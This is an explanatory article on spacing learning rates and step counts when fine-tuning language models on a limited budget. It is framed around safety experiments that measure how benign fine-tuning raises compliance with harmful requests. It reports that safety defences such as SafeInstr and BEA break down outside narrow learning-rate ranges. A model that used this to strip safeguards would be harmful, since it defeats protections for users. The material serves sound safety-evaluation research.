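# Designing learning-rate and step-count sweeps for fine-tuning on a limited compute budget

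## Learning rate, step count, seeds and what a sweep costs

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model, usually on a smaller dataset and for a narrower purpose. Companies use it to fit a chat model to a trade or a house style. Safety researchers use it to test whether such training weakens a model's refusals of dangerous requests, and whether safeguards withstand it. Fine-tuning requires choosing a learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model's weights, and a step count, which is the number of updates. A sweep is a set of training runs that differ in choices like these.

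Training choices such as learning rate can change the answer to a safety question. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, for one pass over Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions with harmless answers. Before training, 0.3% of the model's responses to 330 harmful instructions got the worst rating from an automated judge. Afterwards 16.1% did, and a higher learning rate with smaller batches generally led to worse safety. A result from one run may therefore depend on that run's settings. A sweep can show whether it does, but every extra run uses compute, and the budget (the total compute available for training and evaluation) is limited.

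### What one training step does

A model consists of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. In each step the computer takes a batch of examples and makes two passes through the model, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes as a cycle. The forward pass produces predictions and compares them with the desired answers. The gap between them is the loss. For a chat model the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired text, so a word at probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 and a word at 0.5 adds about 0.69. The backward pass works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Those slopes together form the gradient, written g, and the update is

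θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(θ(t)),

where θ(t) stands for the weights at step t and η for the learning rate.

Training becomes unstable if the learning rate η is too large, because the updates overshoot, and it slows or stalls if η is too small. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on mathematics problems at twelve learning rates. With a batch size of 64, the model's accuracy was 6.9% at a learning rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, 20.5% at 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ and zero at 6.3 × 10⁻³. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which refine the update rule by rescaling the gradient so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step.

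Batch size is the number of examples in one step, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. In Google's example, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make 20 steps per epoch. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used 14,624 training examples in batches of 64 for five epochs, or about 1,140 steps.

Counting in epochs can hide a difference in step count. Qi and colleagues found a harmfulness rate of 16.1% after one epoch on Alpaca but 12.1% after one epoch on Dolly, another set of harmless instructions. Going by the dataset sizes in later studies, an epoch at their batch size of 128 is roughly 390 steps on Alpaca and 114 on Dolly, so the gap could come from the content or from the extra steps. Fraser and colleagues warn against this confusion and cut Alpaca down to Dolly's size to avoid it.

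A schedule sets the learning rate at each step of a run. Many schedules raise it over the first steps (warmup) and lower it towards the end (decay), while a constant schedule keeps it the same throughout.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains small extra matrices. Where the model has a large weight matrix W, LoRA substitutes

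W′ = W + γBA,

in which B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and γ is a constant. Take a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows (a "rank" of 16), the two together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. Training starts with B at zero and A at random values, so the product BA is zero and the first step begins from exactly the original model.

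LoRA saves a great deal of memory but less than a third of the arithmetic. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the multiplications per token (a word or piece of a word) for one N-by-N weight matrix W. Full fine-tuning takes N² in the forward pass and 2N² in the backward pass. LoRA at rank R skips the gradient for W and takes 2N² + 6NR in total, which is slightly more than two thirds of the full fine-tuning count when R is small.

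A learning rate means little without the training method beside it. Thinking Machines swept the rate for 14 models and found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, people often carry their old rate over by mistake when they switch. Qi and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵ with full fine-tuning, and Fraser and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵ with LoRA. The numbers match, but by the tenfold rule Fraser's setting is much the gentler of the two. (The rule describes which rate trains best. Whether the rates that do equal damage to refusals also stand ten to one is a separate matter.)

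### Setting, condition, seed and repeat

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data makes it comply more often with harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues ran a very similar experiment. They trained on Dolly and on Alpaca, gave each resulting model the 440 harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and measured the share of requests for which the model gave substantial help. They also trained one model on its own answers to the same questions, which keeps the mechanics of training but removes most of the new content.

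The experiment could compare three conditions: Dolly, Alpaca, and, as a control, Dolly's questions with the model's own answers. The original model is the baseline and needs evaluation but no training.

A setting is one combination of learning rate, step count and any other value the sweep varies. A rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for 300 steps is one setting, and the same rate for 1,000 steps is another. Each condition can run at each setting.

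A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of the matrix A. A repeat is another training run of the same condition at the same setting with a different seed. Asking one finished model the same 440 questions again is not a repeat. If the model samples its answers at random, the score will change a little, but that change doesn't show how another training run would have scored.

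Compliance is a sensible thing to measure here. *DataShield* (2026) compared models' internal activations before and after harmless fine-tuning and found that the trained models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but their tendency to comply had grown.

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning, sorts the same choices by their role. "Scientific" hyperparameters are the ones under study (the conditions, in the example). "Nuisance" hyperparameters have to vary for the comparison to be fair, and the learning rate is normally one of them. "Fixed" hyperparameters stay constant, which limits the conclusion to the values used, such as a batch size of 64. An engineer tuning for performance needs only the best nuisance values, whereas a safety researcher may need to know what happens at all the values that users would plausibly choose.

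### Four kinds of claim

How many settings and repeats an experiment needs depends on what the researcher wants to assert.

An effect claim, which says that fine-tuning changes a safety-relevant behaviour, has to specify the settings where it holds. Repeated runs at those settings refute the claim if they show no change from the baseline beyond chance variation, but finding no change at other settings does not refute it. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and measured the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe response. It was 15.96% with ordinary training values and 4.62% after they tuned the learning rate, batch size and related values. With ORCA, a different harmless dataset, it was 0.19% or less. These results fit the claim that fine-tuning on Dolly with ordinary values damages safety, but not the broader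 claim that harmless fine-tuning does. Some of the improvement from tuning may also come from a general reluctance to answer, since the tuned model's score on harmless prompts fell from 80.48 to 74.76.

A null claim is a claim that fine-tuning leaves the behaviour unchanged within a stated margin, say two percentage points. One setting within its scope where the average change exceeds the margin refutes it. Badly chosen settings can easily produce a null result. At a very low learning rate the model barely changes, as with the 6.9% accuracy in Lee's sweep, so it keeps refusing. At the other extreme the model breaks. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after five epochs compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero, apparently because the models' abilities had collapsed. A model that can't write a coherent answer scores perfectly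 on a refusal test, so a null claim needs a check that the model has learned its task and can still do ordinary ones.

A comparison claim says that one method or condition is safer than another. It fails if the difference vanishes or reverses at settings the claim covers, or once each side has a suitable learning rate. In the clearest example, which concerns accuracy rather than safety, Lee and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that starts from different values of A and B. On Gemma-3-1B with batches of 64, PiSSA scored 13.7% and LoRA 9.1% at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, but at 1.1 × 10⁻³ PiSSA scored 15.5% and LoRA 19.8%. With the best rate for each, the scores were 20.7% and 20.5%. An experimenter who tested only one rate could honestly have reported either ranking. Of the 64 earlier LoRA studies that Lee and colleagues checked, 46 gave results at a single fixed rate.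 Chance can also produce a ranking, so Fraser and colleagues ask for an uncertainty estimate to support any statement that one model is "safer" than another.

A resistance claim is a claim that a safeguard survives every fine-tuning run within stated limits, such as up to 1,000 steps at any learning rate up to 10⁻³. A single run within those limits that defeats the safeguard refutes the claim, however well the safeguard does on average. *AsFT* (2025), which presents a defence that restricts the direction of weight updates, tested two rival defences, SafeInstr and BEA, across learning rates. Both worked well within a narrow range, but harmful responses rose quickly outside it. These results deserve some caution because they come from a paper presenting a competing method. If they are right, a resistance claim for SafeInstr or BEA could hold only if its limits excluded learning rates outside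 that range, and someone trying to remove the safeguard has no reason to respect such limits.

### What the full design costs

The cost of a sweep is a product. When all runs have the same length,

training steps = conditions × settings × seeds × steps per run,

and

total cost = training steps × cost per step + models evaluated × cost per evaluation.

When run lengths differ, the total number of training steps is the sum of the steps in each run. Six learning rates and three step counts (100, 300 and 1,000) make 18 settings. Running each setting with five seeds under the three conditions above takes 3 × 18 × 5 = 270 runs.

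| Steps per run | Runs | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9,000 |
| 300 | 90 | 27,000 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 90,000 |
| Total | 270 | 126,000 |

The longest runs are a third of the total but take 71% of the steps, so the number of runs is a misleading measure of this budget. Evaluating checkpoints saved partway through the long runs can replace some of the short ones. Evaluation adds 270 × 440 = 118,800 responses, which a judge must grade. Generating and grading 440 responses takes a noticeable share of the compute for a 100-step run, which trains on 6,400 examples at batch size 64, but a minor share for a 1,000-step run.

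Whether a group can afford a sweep depends mostly on the model. Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini once on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, whose examples are longer. At the same price per example, 126,000 steps in batches of 32 would cost about $960 on Alpaca or $2,090 on Dolly, which a funded group could afford. Even so, the price led them to repeat GPT-4o-mini training across seeds only on Alpaca. Their experiments on open models produced 150 checkpoints from what works out to 30 runs, all at one learning rate. Lee and colleagues did many more runs on Gemma-3-1B, testing five methods with three batch sizes, twelve learning rates and three repeats, for a total of 540. Although that model has only a billion weights, they tested fewer methods on it than on a smaller model to keep the study feasible.

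Larger models quickly put the full design out of budget. Compute per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a 70-billion-weight model needs about ten times as much compute per step as a 7-billion one. Each added factor also multiplies the number of runs. Testing three batch sizes turns 270 runs into 810, and adding a second model makes 1,620. Google describes the same tradeoff for tuning in general. A limited budget has to cover enough conditions, a wide enough range of settings and a dense enough sample within that range, so improving any of these requires either more runs or cuts to the others. Safety experiments also need repeated runs with different seeds, because in Fraser's study the choice of seed could move a compliance score by as much as nine percentage points.

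## Choosing the range and spacing of learning rates

A sweep over learning rates needs a lowest rate, a highest rate and a rule for spacing the rates between them. Each rate is usually a constant multiple of the one before, as in 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³. This multiple is called the grid ratio, where a grid is a list of values fixed in advance. Multiplying suits learning rates because the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the current rate. Adding 10⁻⁵ to a rate of 10⁻⁵ roughly doubles how far each step moves the weights, while adding it to a rate of 10⁻³ increases that distance by only about 1%.

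Spacing learning rates evenly on a linear scale would waste most of the runs. Thirteen rates spaced this way from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² are about 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ apart. When Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B with LoRA and a batch size of 64, the best rate was 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is between the first two rates. Eight of the thirteen would be above 3.6 × 10⁻³, where accuracy had already dropped below 2%.

### Why usable rates differ between methods

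A simple example shows why the learning rate η has an upper limit. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½λx², where x is the distance from the lowest point and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so one step of plain gradient descent turns x into (1 − ηλ)x. The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which means η must be below 2/λ. A model has many directions but usually one learning rate, so the largest curvature, λmax, sets the limit at 2/λmax.

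Curvature can differ more than 60-fold between methods. Lee and colleagues estimated λmax at the start of training for LoRA and for variants that initialize the matrices A and B differently. In one layer of the small model Qwen3-0.6B, λmax was 4.7 for LoRA, 53.8 for PiSSA and 297.3 for OLoRA. The corresponding learning-rate limits, 2/λmax, are 0.43, 0.037 and 0.0067.

The best rates were hundreds or thousands of times lower than these limits because the formula describes plain gradient descent and the runs used AdamW. The formula is still useful for estimating the ratio between two methods' best rates, but only roughly. PiSSA had about 10 times LoRA's curvature and needed a rate 10 times lower, as the formula predicts. OLoRA had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but needed a rate only about 18 times lower. On Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA's best rate was 1.8 to 3.2 times lower than LoRA's, depending on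 batch size. Curvature is therefore a fair guide to whether a grid should move up or down, but it predicts the size of the move poorly.

### How many rates a range needs

A grid with ratio r that runs from a low rate to a high one contains

n = 1 + log(high/low) / log(r)

rates. In the worst case the optimum sits midway between two neighbours on the logarithmic scale, and the nearest rate then misses it by a factor of √r. For a range of three powers of ten, such as 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², the options are these.

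| Grid ratio | Rates needed | Largest miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3.16 times |
| 3.16 | 7 | 1.78 times |
| 1.78 | 13 | 1.33 times |

Uneven spacing loses some of this precision. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) used nine rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, following the pattern 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 within each factor of ten. Some neighbouring rates are a factor of 1.4 apart and others a factor of 3, so the best rate in the range could differ from the nearest tested rate by a factor of up to 1.73. Nine rates spaced by a constant ratio over the same range would have reduced that factor to 1.33.

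### What a coarse grid can miss

How much the score drops when a sweep misses the best learning rate depends on how sharp the peak is. The sweep by Lee and colleagues is dense enough to measure this drop, because a reader can remove learning rates from it and see what a sparser sweep would have found.

An audit of 64 earlier papers counted the learning rate as tuned only if a paper tried at least three values for the baseline, ordinary LoRA. Only one of them varied learning rate, batch size and rank.

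They then ran the comparison themselves, testing ordinary LoRA and nine variants on models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights. They tried four learning rates per power of ten, so each rate was 1.78 times the one below it. They ran each setting three times on the two smaller models and once on the two larger ones. On Qwen3-0.6B, where they tested all ten methods on mathematics, the methods' best scores were within 0.84 percentage points of each other, even though their best learning rates differed by up to a factor of 18. On the other models they mostly tested five methods, and the best scores were usually within two points of each other.

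*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from over 3,000 experiments with 20 variants. Performance was more sensitive to the learning rate than to other training choices, and well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of the variants meant to improve on it. Both studies measured task performance, so neither shows whether the methods are equally safe at their best learning rates.

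Here are the mean accuracies for two of the methods on Gemma-3-1B, with a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.88 | 11.11 |
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.12 | 13.67 |
| 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.79 | 15.56 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13.23 | 18.11 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 15.65 | 19.52 |
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.54 | 20.68 |
| 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 19.73 | 20.59 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.46 | 19.11 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.83 | 15.53 |
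| 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 13.33 | 9.57 |
| 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.48 | 5.78 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻³ | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Keeping every fourth rate leaves a grid with a ratio of 10. There are four such grids, depending on which rate comes first.

| First rate kept | Best LoRA score (%) | Best PiSSA score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 19.83 | 19.52 |
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 17.54 | 20.68 |
| 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 19.73 | 20.59 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 20.46 | 19.11 |

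In the worst case, the coarse grid understates LoRA's score by 2.92 points. By comparison, the best scores of the five methods on this task differ by 0.52 points when batch size is also tuned, and by 0.95 at a batch size of 64. The choice of coarse grid can also change which method scores higher. PiSSA leads LoRA by 3.14 points on one grid but trails it by 1.35 on another, even though both methods use the same three rates in each comparison.

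Keeping every second learning rate, so that each is 3.16 times the one before, loses at most 0.63 points for LoRA and 0.09 for PiSSA. LoRA's three runs at its best rate had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, so a loss of 0.63 is hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing the ratio to 1.78 would double the number of runs for very little gain.

Gemma's peak is fairly narrow. On Qwen3-0.6B at rank 128, however, LoRA's accuracy stayed between 48.4% and 49.6% from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, and a ratio of 10 between neighboring learning rates would have lost at most 0.65 points wherever the grid started. Because the width of the peak is unknown before the first sweep, a ratio of about 3 is a sensible starting point.

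### The slope below the optimum and the cliff above it

LoRA's accuracy on Gemma falls faster above the peak than it rises below it. It climbs by at most 2.5 points per grid step up to the peak, then drops by 6.5 points between 1.1 × 10⁻³ and 2 × 10⁻³ and by another 11.9 in the next step. The drop can be even steeper: on Llama-2-7B with a batch size of 128, LoRA scored 35.66% at 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ and zero at 1.1 × 10⁻³, though each rate was run only once.

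The simple model of a curved loss explains the asymmetry. A rate that is too low leaves training unfinished, and halving it roughly doubles the steps needed to get as far. A rate above the limit moves the model further from the lowest point with every step. The distance shrinks by 20% per step when ηλ is 1.8 but grows by 20% per step when ηλ is 2.2, which makes it about 80 million times larger after 100 steps. Real runs don't always diverge like this, because one that overshoots may land somewhere flatter and recover. Even so, Gemma's sample answers from LoRA runs at 2 × 10⁻³ and above were repetitive gibberish.

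*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found the same kind of cliff on larger models. The study trained nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four companies' datasets, with LoRA learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³. The final model predicted held-out examples no better than the original in 38 runs, all of them LoRA runs at the top rate, including all 16 runs of Llama-3.1-8B at that rate.

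A learning rate that works with decay can be too high without it. O'Neill and colleagues mostly used cosine decay, which lowers the rate smoothly over the run, and repeated part of the sweep on Qwen3-8B with a constant rate. The constant schedule did slightly better at 10⁻⁴ and worse in all six comparisons at 10⁻³. At 3 × 10⁻³, the constant runs became so unstable that their final loss was 1.7 to 5.0 above its lowest point during training.

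If the budget allows only one learning rate, it is safer to guess a little low. On Gemma, a rate two grid steps below LoRA's best loses 2.9 points, while a rate two steps above loses 7.1.

### When the best rate is at the edge

If the lowest or highest rate in the grid gives the best score, the true optimum may lie outside the grid. Researchers can then add rates in that direction until the score gets clearly worse. For example, if a researcher had tested LoRA on Gemma only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, the best score would have been 17.54%, at the highest rate, with scores still rising. Testing three more rates at the same spacing would have revealed the peak and the first sign of decline beyond it.

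In the rank experiments of *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, the selected learning rate for LoRA with Adam on a mathematics dataset was 10⁻³ at ranks 2 and 4. That was the highest rate in the sweep, so the best rate at those ranks may well be higher. Readers can see this only because the paper lists the whole grid. Lee and colleagues complain that many LoRA papers report only their final, tuned result, so readers can't tell whether the search covered the optimum. Publishing the score at every rate solves this problem and requires no extra training runs.

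### Centring a grid on earlier evidence

Earlier results can often narrow the range of three powers of ten. The most common case is a move from full fine-tuning to LoRA, for which Thinking Machines recommends multiplying the learning rate by ten. For runs of under about 100 steps, it suggests multiplying by 15 instead, based on evidence it calls anecdotal. One reason is that changes to LoRA's A matrix have little effect until the B matrix has grown from zero, and a short run spends much of its time in that phase.

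No theory yet explains the factor of ten. Thinking Machines tried to derive it and got the model's hidden size (the length of its internal vectors) divided by 2α, where α is the constant in LoRA's multiplier γ = α/r and r here is the rank. With a hidden size of 4,096 and an α of 32, this formula gives 64 rather than ten.

O'Neill and colleagues found a larger ratio of about 33, with the best LoRA rate at 10⁻³ and the best full fine-tuning rate near 3 × 10⁻⁵. Adjacent rates in their grid differed by a factor of about 3.16, so each optimum could be off by a factor of up to 1.78 and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 10 to 105. The schedules also differed, which may explain part of the gap. Thinking Machines used a constant rate, and O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA tolerates higher rates with cosine decay, but O'Neill's group did not repeat that comparison for full fine-tuning.

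Knowing the correct ratio between the LoRA and full fine-tuning learning rates is not enough to place the grid correctly. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. At the conventional rates of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points over 15 seeds per method. They then tried six rates for each method, from an eighth of the conventional rate to five times it. Both methods did best at a quarter of their conventional rates, so the best rates were still ten times apart. But using the conventional rate had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. In a new comparison at the better rates, LoRA led by 0.37 points, well within the two-point margin they had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent.

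A learning rate from an earlier LoRA run is also hard to reuse without knowing the run's α and rank. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 and found that the best rate moved by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Lee and colleagues set α equal to the rank, which keeps the multiplier γ at 1, and found that the best rate was 5.6 times higher at rank 4 than at rank 256. These results are consistent because a higher rank makes the early updates larger when γ is fixed, so the learning rate has to come down. Keeping α fixed instead makes γ fall as the rank rises, which largely cancels the effect.

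The evidence on how batch size affects the best learning rate is less consistent. LoRA's best rate on Gemma rose from 2 × 10⁻⁴ at a batch size of 16 to 1.1 × 10⁻³ at 128. O'Neill and colleagues covered an equally wide range of batch sizes and found almost no shift in the best rate, although their grid was fine enough to detect a change that large. Until someone explains the difference, a researcher who changes the batch size should widen the grid.

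Suppose full fine-tuning did best at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the next experiment uses LoRA. Multiplying that rate by the ratios of 10 and 33 gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 6.6 × 10⁻⁴, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. Adding two rates on each side, spaced by a factor of 3.16, gives a grid of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, 1.1 × 10⁻³ and 3.6 × 10⁻³. On the Gemma table, this sweep would have found the 19.83% score, with lower scores on both sides, in five runs instead of twelve. Results from a model that takes less compute to train can also be used to centre a grid, but this has its own risks.

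### Whether the same grid suits a safety measure

When a sweep is designed around task accuracy, the goal is to find a peak, and the curve is fairly flat near it. A safety score may have no peak in the useful range. It may stay near the original model's score at low learning rates and then change quickly over a narrow band. A grid can locate that change only to within the ratio between adjacent rates.

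In an invented example, compliance with harmful requests rises from 2% to 30% between learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ and then levels off, while accuracy follows the LoRA column for Gemma. Five closely spaced rates around the accuracy peak, from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³, would all give about 30% compliance, so the researcher would conclude that the learning rate makes no difference to safety. Seven rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², each 3.16 times the last, would show the rise.

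Published results show that safety changes with the learning rate, but not exactly at which rates. In *DataRx* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on seven ordinary tasks at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rate generally gave better task accuracy, but on most tasks it also gave a much larger rise in the share of harmful prompts that succeeded. Someone who tunes only for accuracy would therefore tend to pick the more damaging rate. Because the experiment used only two rates, a factor of ten apart, its results can't show whether the rise is gradual or sudden. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), Qwen3-8B complied with 13.9% of harmful questions after training at 10⁻⁵ on the riskiest part of Dolly, and with substantially more at higher rates. Fraser and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had generally not explored how the learning rate affects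 the loss of safety.

The highest learning rates in a safety sweep need particular care, because automated judges misclassify the output of broken models. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions. The model began to answer safety questions with single characters too, and Llama Guard 3, an automated safety judge, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The narrow answer format caused this, not a high learning rate, but a model trained at too high a rate also produces meaningless text. Such a model can equally score as perfectly safe on a refusal test, so neither a high nor a low safety score is informative at these rates. Vishnubhotla and colleagues checked for incoherence by measuring how improbable the text was under GPT-2, an older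 language model. A similar check at every learning rate would show where the usable range ends.

The edge rule therefore changes for a safety grid, which should continue upwards past the accuracy peak until the model's answers stop making sense, even if accuracy has been falling for several successive rates. At the lower end, the original model is equivalent to a learning rate of zero and provides a reference that needs no training. The grid reaches low enough once the safety score at its lowest rate differs from the original model's by no more than chance. For a resistance claim, the grid's range should instead match the limits stated in the claim. If those limits allow any rate up to 10⁻³, the grid has to include 10⁻³.

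## Choosing step counts together with learning rates

Step counts, like learning rates, are best spaced by a constant factor, because later steps usually change the result less than earlier ones. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, the loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. With this relationship, going from 100 steps to 300 improves the loss about as much as going from 300 to 900. Step counts of 100, 300 and 1,000 therefore split the improvement almost equally, whereas with 100, 550 and 1,000, the first gap covers almost three times as much improvement as the second.

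Finding the best learning rate first and the best step count afterwards doesn't work reliably, because a low rate may just need more steps, and the rate that performs best in a short run may not be the best in a longer one.

### How the best rate depends on the number of steps

The simple curved loss from the previous section can show both problems once it includes noise. Take a curvature of 1 and a starting distance of 1 from the lowest point. Each batch gives a slightly wrong idea of where that point is, with an error that averages zero and has a variance of 1. After t steps at rate η, the expected squared distance from the true lowest point is

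(1 − η)^(2t) + [η / (2 − η)] · [1 − (1 − η)^(2t)].

The first term is what remains of the starting distance, and the second is jitter from the noisy batches.

| Rate | 100 steps | 300 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 0.138 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.819 | 0.549 | 0.136 |

A researcher who compared rates at 100 steps would pick 0.1 and then find that extra steps don't help, because the jitter never shrinks. At 1,000 steps, the middle rate is ten times better. For the same reason, stopping weak runs early is risky. The table also shows that a rate of 0.01 for 100 steps and a rate of 0.001 for 1,000 steps give almost the same result, 0.138 and 0.136. As long as jitter is minor, the outcome depends mainly on the rate multiplied by the number of steps.

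In pretraining experiments, longer runs consistently need lower learning rates. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) calls this a robust finding at a fixed batch size, but papers disagree on the size of the effect. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), the best rate was inversely proportional to the square root of the run length, whereas the 2026 paper supports the cube root. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 would then lower the best rate by a factor of 3.2 or 2.2, at most about one place on a grid whose neighboring rates differ by a factor of 3.16. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024) fitted a formula of this kind to shorter pretraining runs and used it to predict the best rate for longer ones.

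The shift seems smaller in fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues found that the best range of LoRA rates moved only slightly downward as they trained for longer. O'Neill and colleagues provide indirect evidence too. Every run in their main sweep made one pass over 5,000 examples, so raising the batch size from 8 to 64 also cut the step count from 625 to 78. Both changes should raise the best rate, but it barely moved. A grid that suits 100-step fine-tuning runs will probably still contain the best rate at 1,000 steps if it has at least one spare rate at the lower end.

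### Short-horizon bias

The warning about tuning on short runs goes back to Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They compared two schedules for the learning rate and momentum (a setting that carries part of each update into the next) on a noisy curved loss like the one above, but with 1,000 directions of very different steepness. The schedule chosen to minimise the loss at the next step ended with a loss of 63.86, while the one chosen to minimise the loss at step 250 ended with 4.25.

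The short-sighted schedule did worse because it cut the learning rate almost immediately. This reduced the jitter in the steep directions, which lowered the loss right away, but left the rate too low to make progress in the flat directions. Without noise, the two schedules matched, and in theory the bias also disappears if every direction is equally steep. Wu and colleagues tuned schedules for 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps on a small network that reads handwritten digits. When they trained for 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for 100 gave a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the one tuned for 20,000, although the gap in errors was less drastic.

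Wu's short runs favour rates that are too low, while those in the table above and in the pretraining studies favour rates that are too high. This is probably because the quickest way to reduce the loss differs between the two cases. If jitter makes up much of the loss, lowering the rate helps at once. If the model still needs to improve a lot, or if the schedule will remove the jitter at the end anyway, a high rate helps more. One of Wu's experiments supports this explanation, because adding 50 steps of decay to runs at fixed rates shifted the advantage towards higher rates.

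*Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (Shen and Li, October 2026) trained looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times. It trained them from scratch, so the results concern pretraining. It tried three learning rates at two training lengths. These are the mean losses over two seeds for one of its two methods (lower is better).

| Updates | Rate 0.004 | Rate 0.008 | Rate 0.016 |
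|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.2793 | 3.2577 | 3.2552 |
| 16,384 | 3.0559 | 3.0463 | 3.0633 |

The selected learning rate was 0.016 for the short runs of 4,096 updates and 0.008 for the long runs, where 0.016 was the worst of the three. Using 0.016 for the long runs would have made the result 0.017 worse, about seven times its advantage over 0.008 in the short runs. But 0.016 was the highest rate in the grid, so the best rate for the short runs may be higher still. With one of the two seeds, 0.008 did slightly better even in the short runs. The other method led to the same two choices with both seeds, so the direction of the shift is more certain than its size.

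Run length can also change which method performs better. Shen and Li compared a method that computes gradients through the last eight passes with one that uses only the last four and makes more updates in the time saved. With separately selected learning rates and two fresh seeds, the four-pass method did better at the small budget and narrowly worse at the large one. On a bigger model, its lead shrank but did not disappear. Claims about how methods compare in long training therefore need evidence from long runs.

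### Three step counts from one run

Testing 100, 300 and 1,000 steps in separate runs takes 1,400 steps per learning rate and seed. Saving checkpoints at steps 100 and 300 of a single 1,000-step run gives the same three measurements in 1,000 steps, 29% fewer. In the example from the first section, this reduces 270 runs with 126,000 training steps to 90 runs with 90,000. The amount of evaluation stays the same because there are still 270 models to test. The three checkpoints from each run share a seed, so they don't count as three repeats.

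This works under a constant learning rate. With the same seed and data order, the first 100 steps of the long run are then exactly what a 100-step run would do. (Any warmup must last a fixed number of steps, because a warmup of 5% would take 5 steps in one run and 50 in the other.)

Checkpoints from a long run can't replace shorter runs when the learning rate decays on a schedule set by the final length. Under cosine decay to zero, a 300-step run has a learning rate of zero at step 300, while a 1,000-step run is still at 79% of its peak. The Kempner Institute's *Anytime Pretraining* explains that cosine decay requires the total length in advance. Shen and Li also state that checkpoints from their longer runs cannot replace separately trained shorter ones. O'Neill and colleagues therefore ran 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs separately in their study of training length, which takes 15 epochs of training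 instead of the 8 needed with checkpoints.

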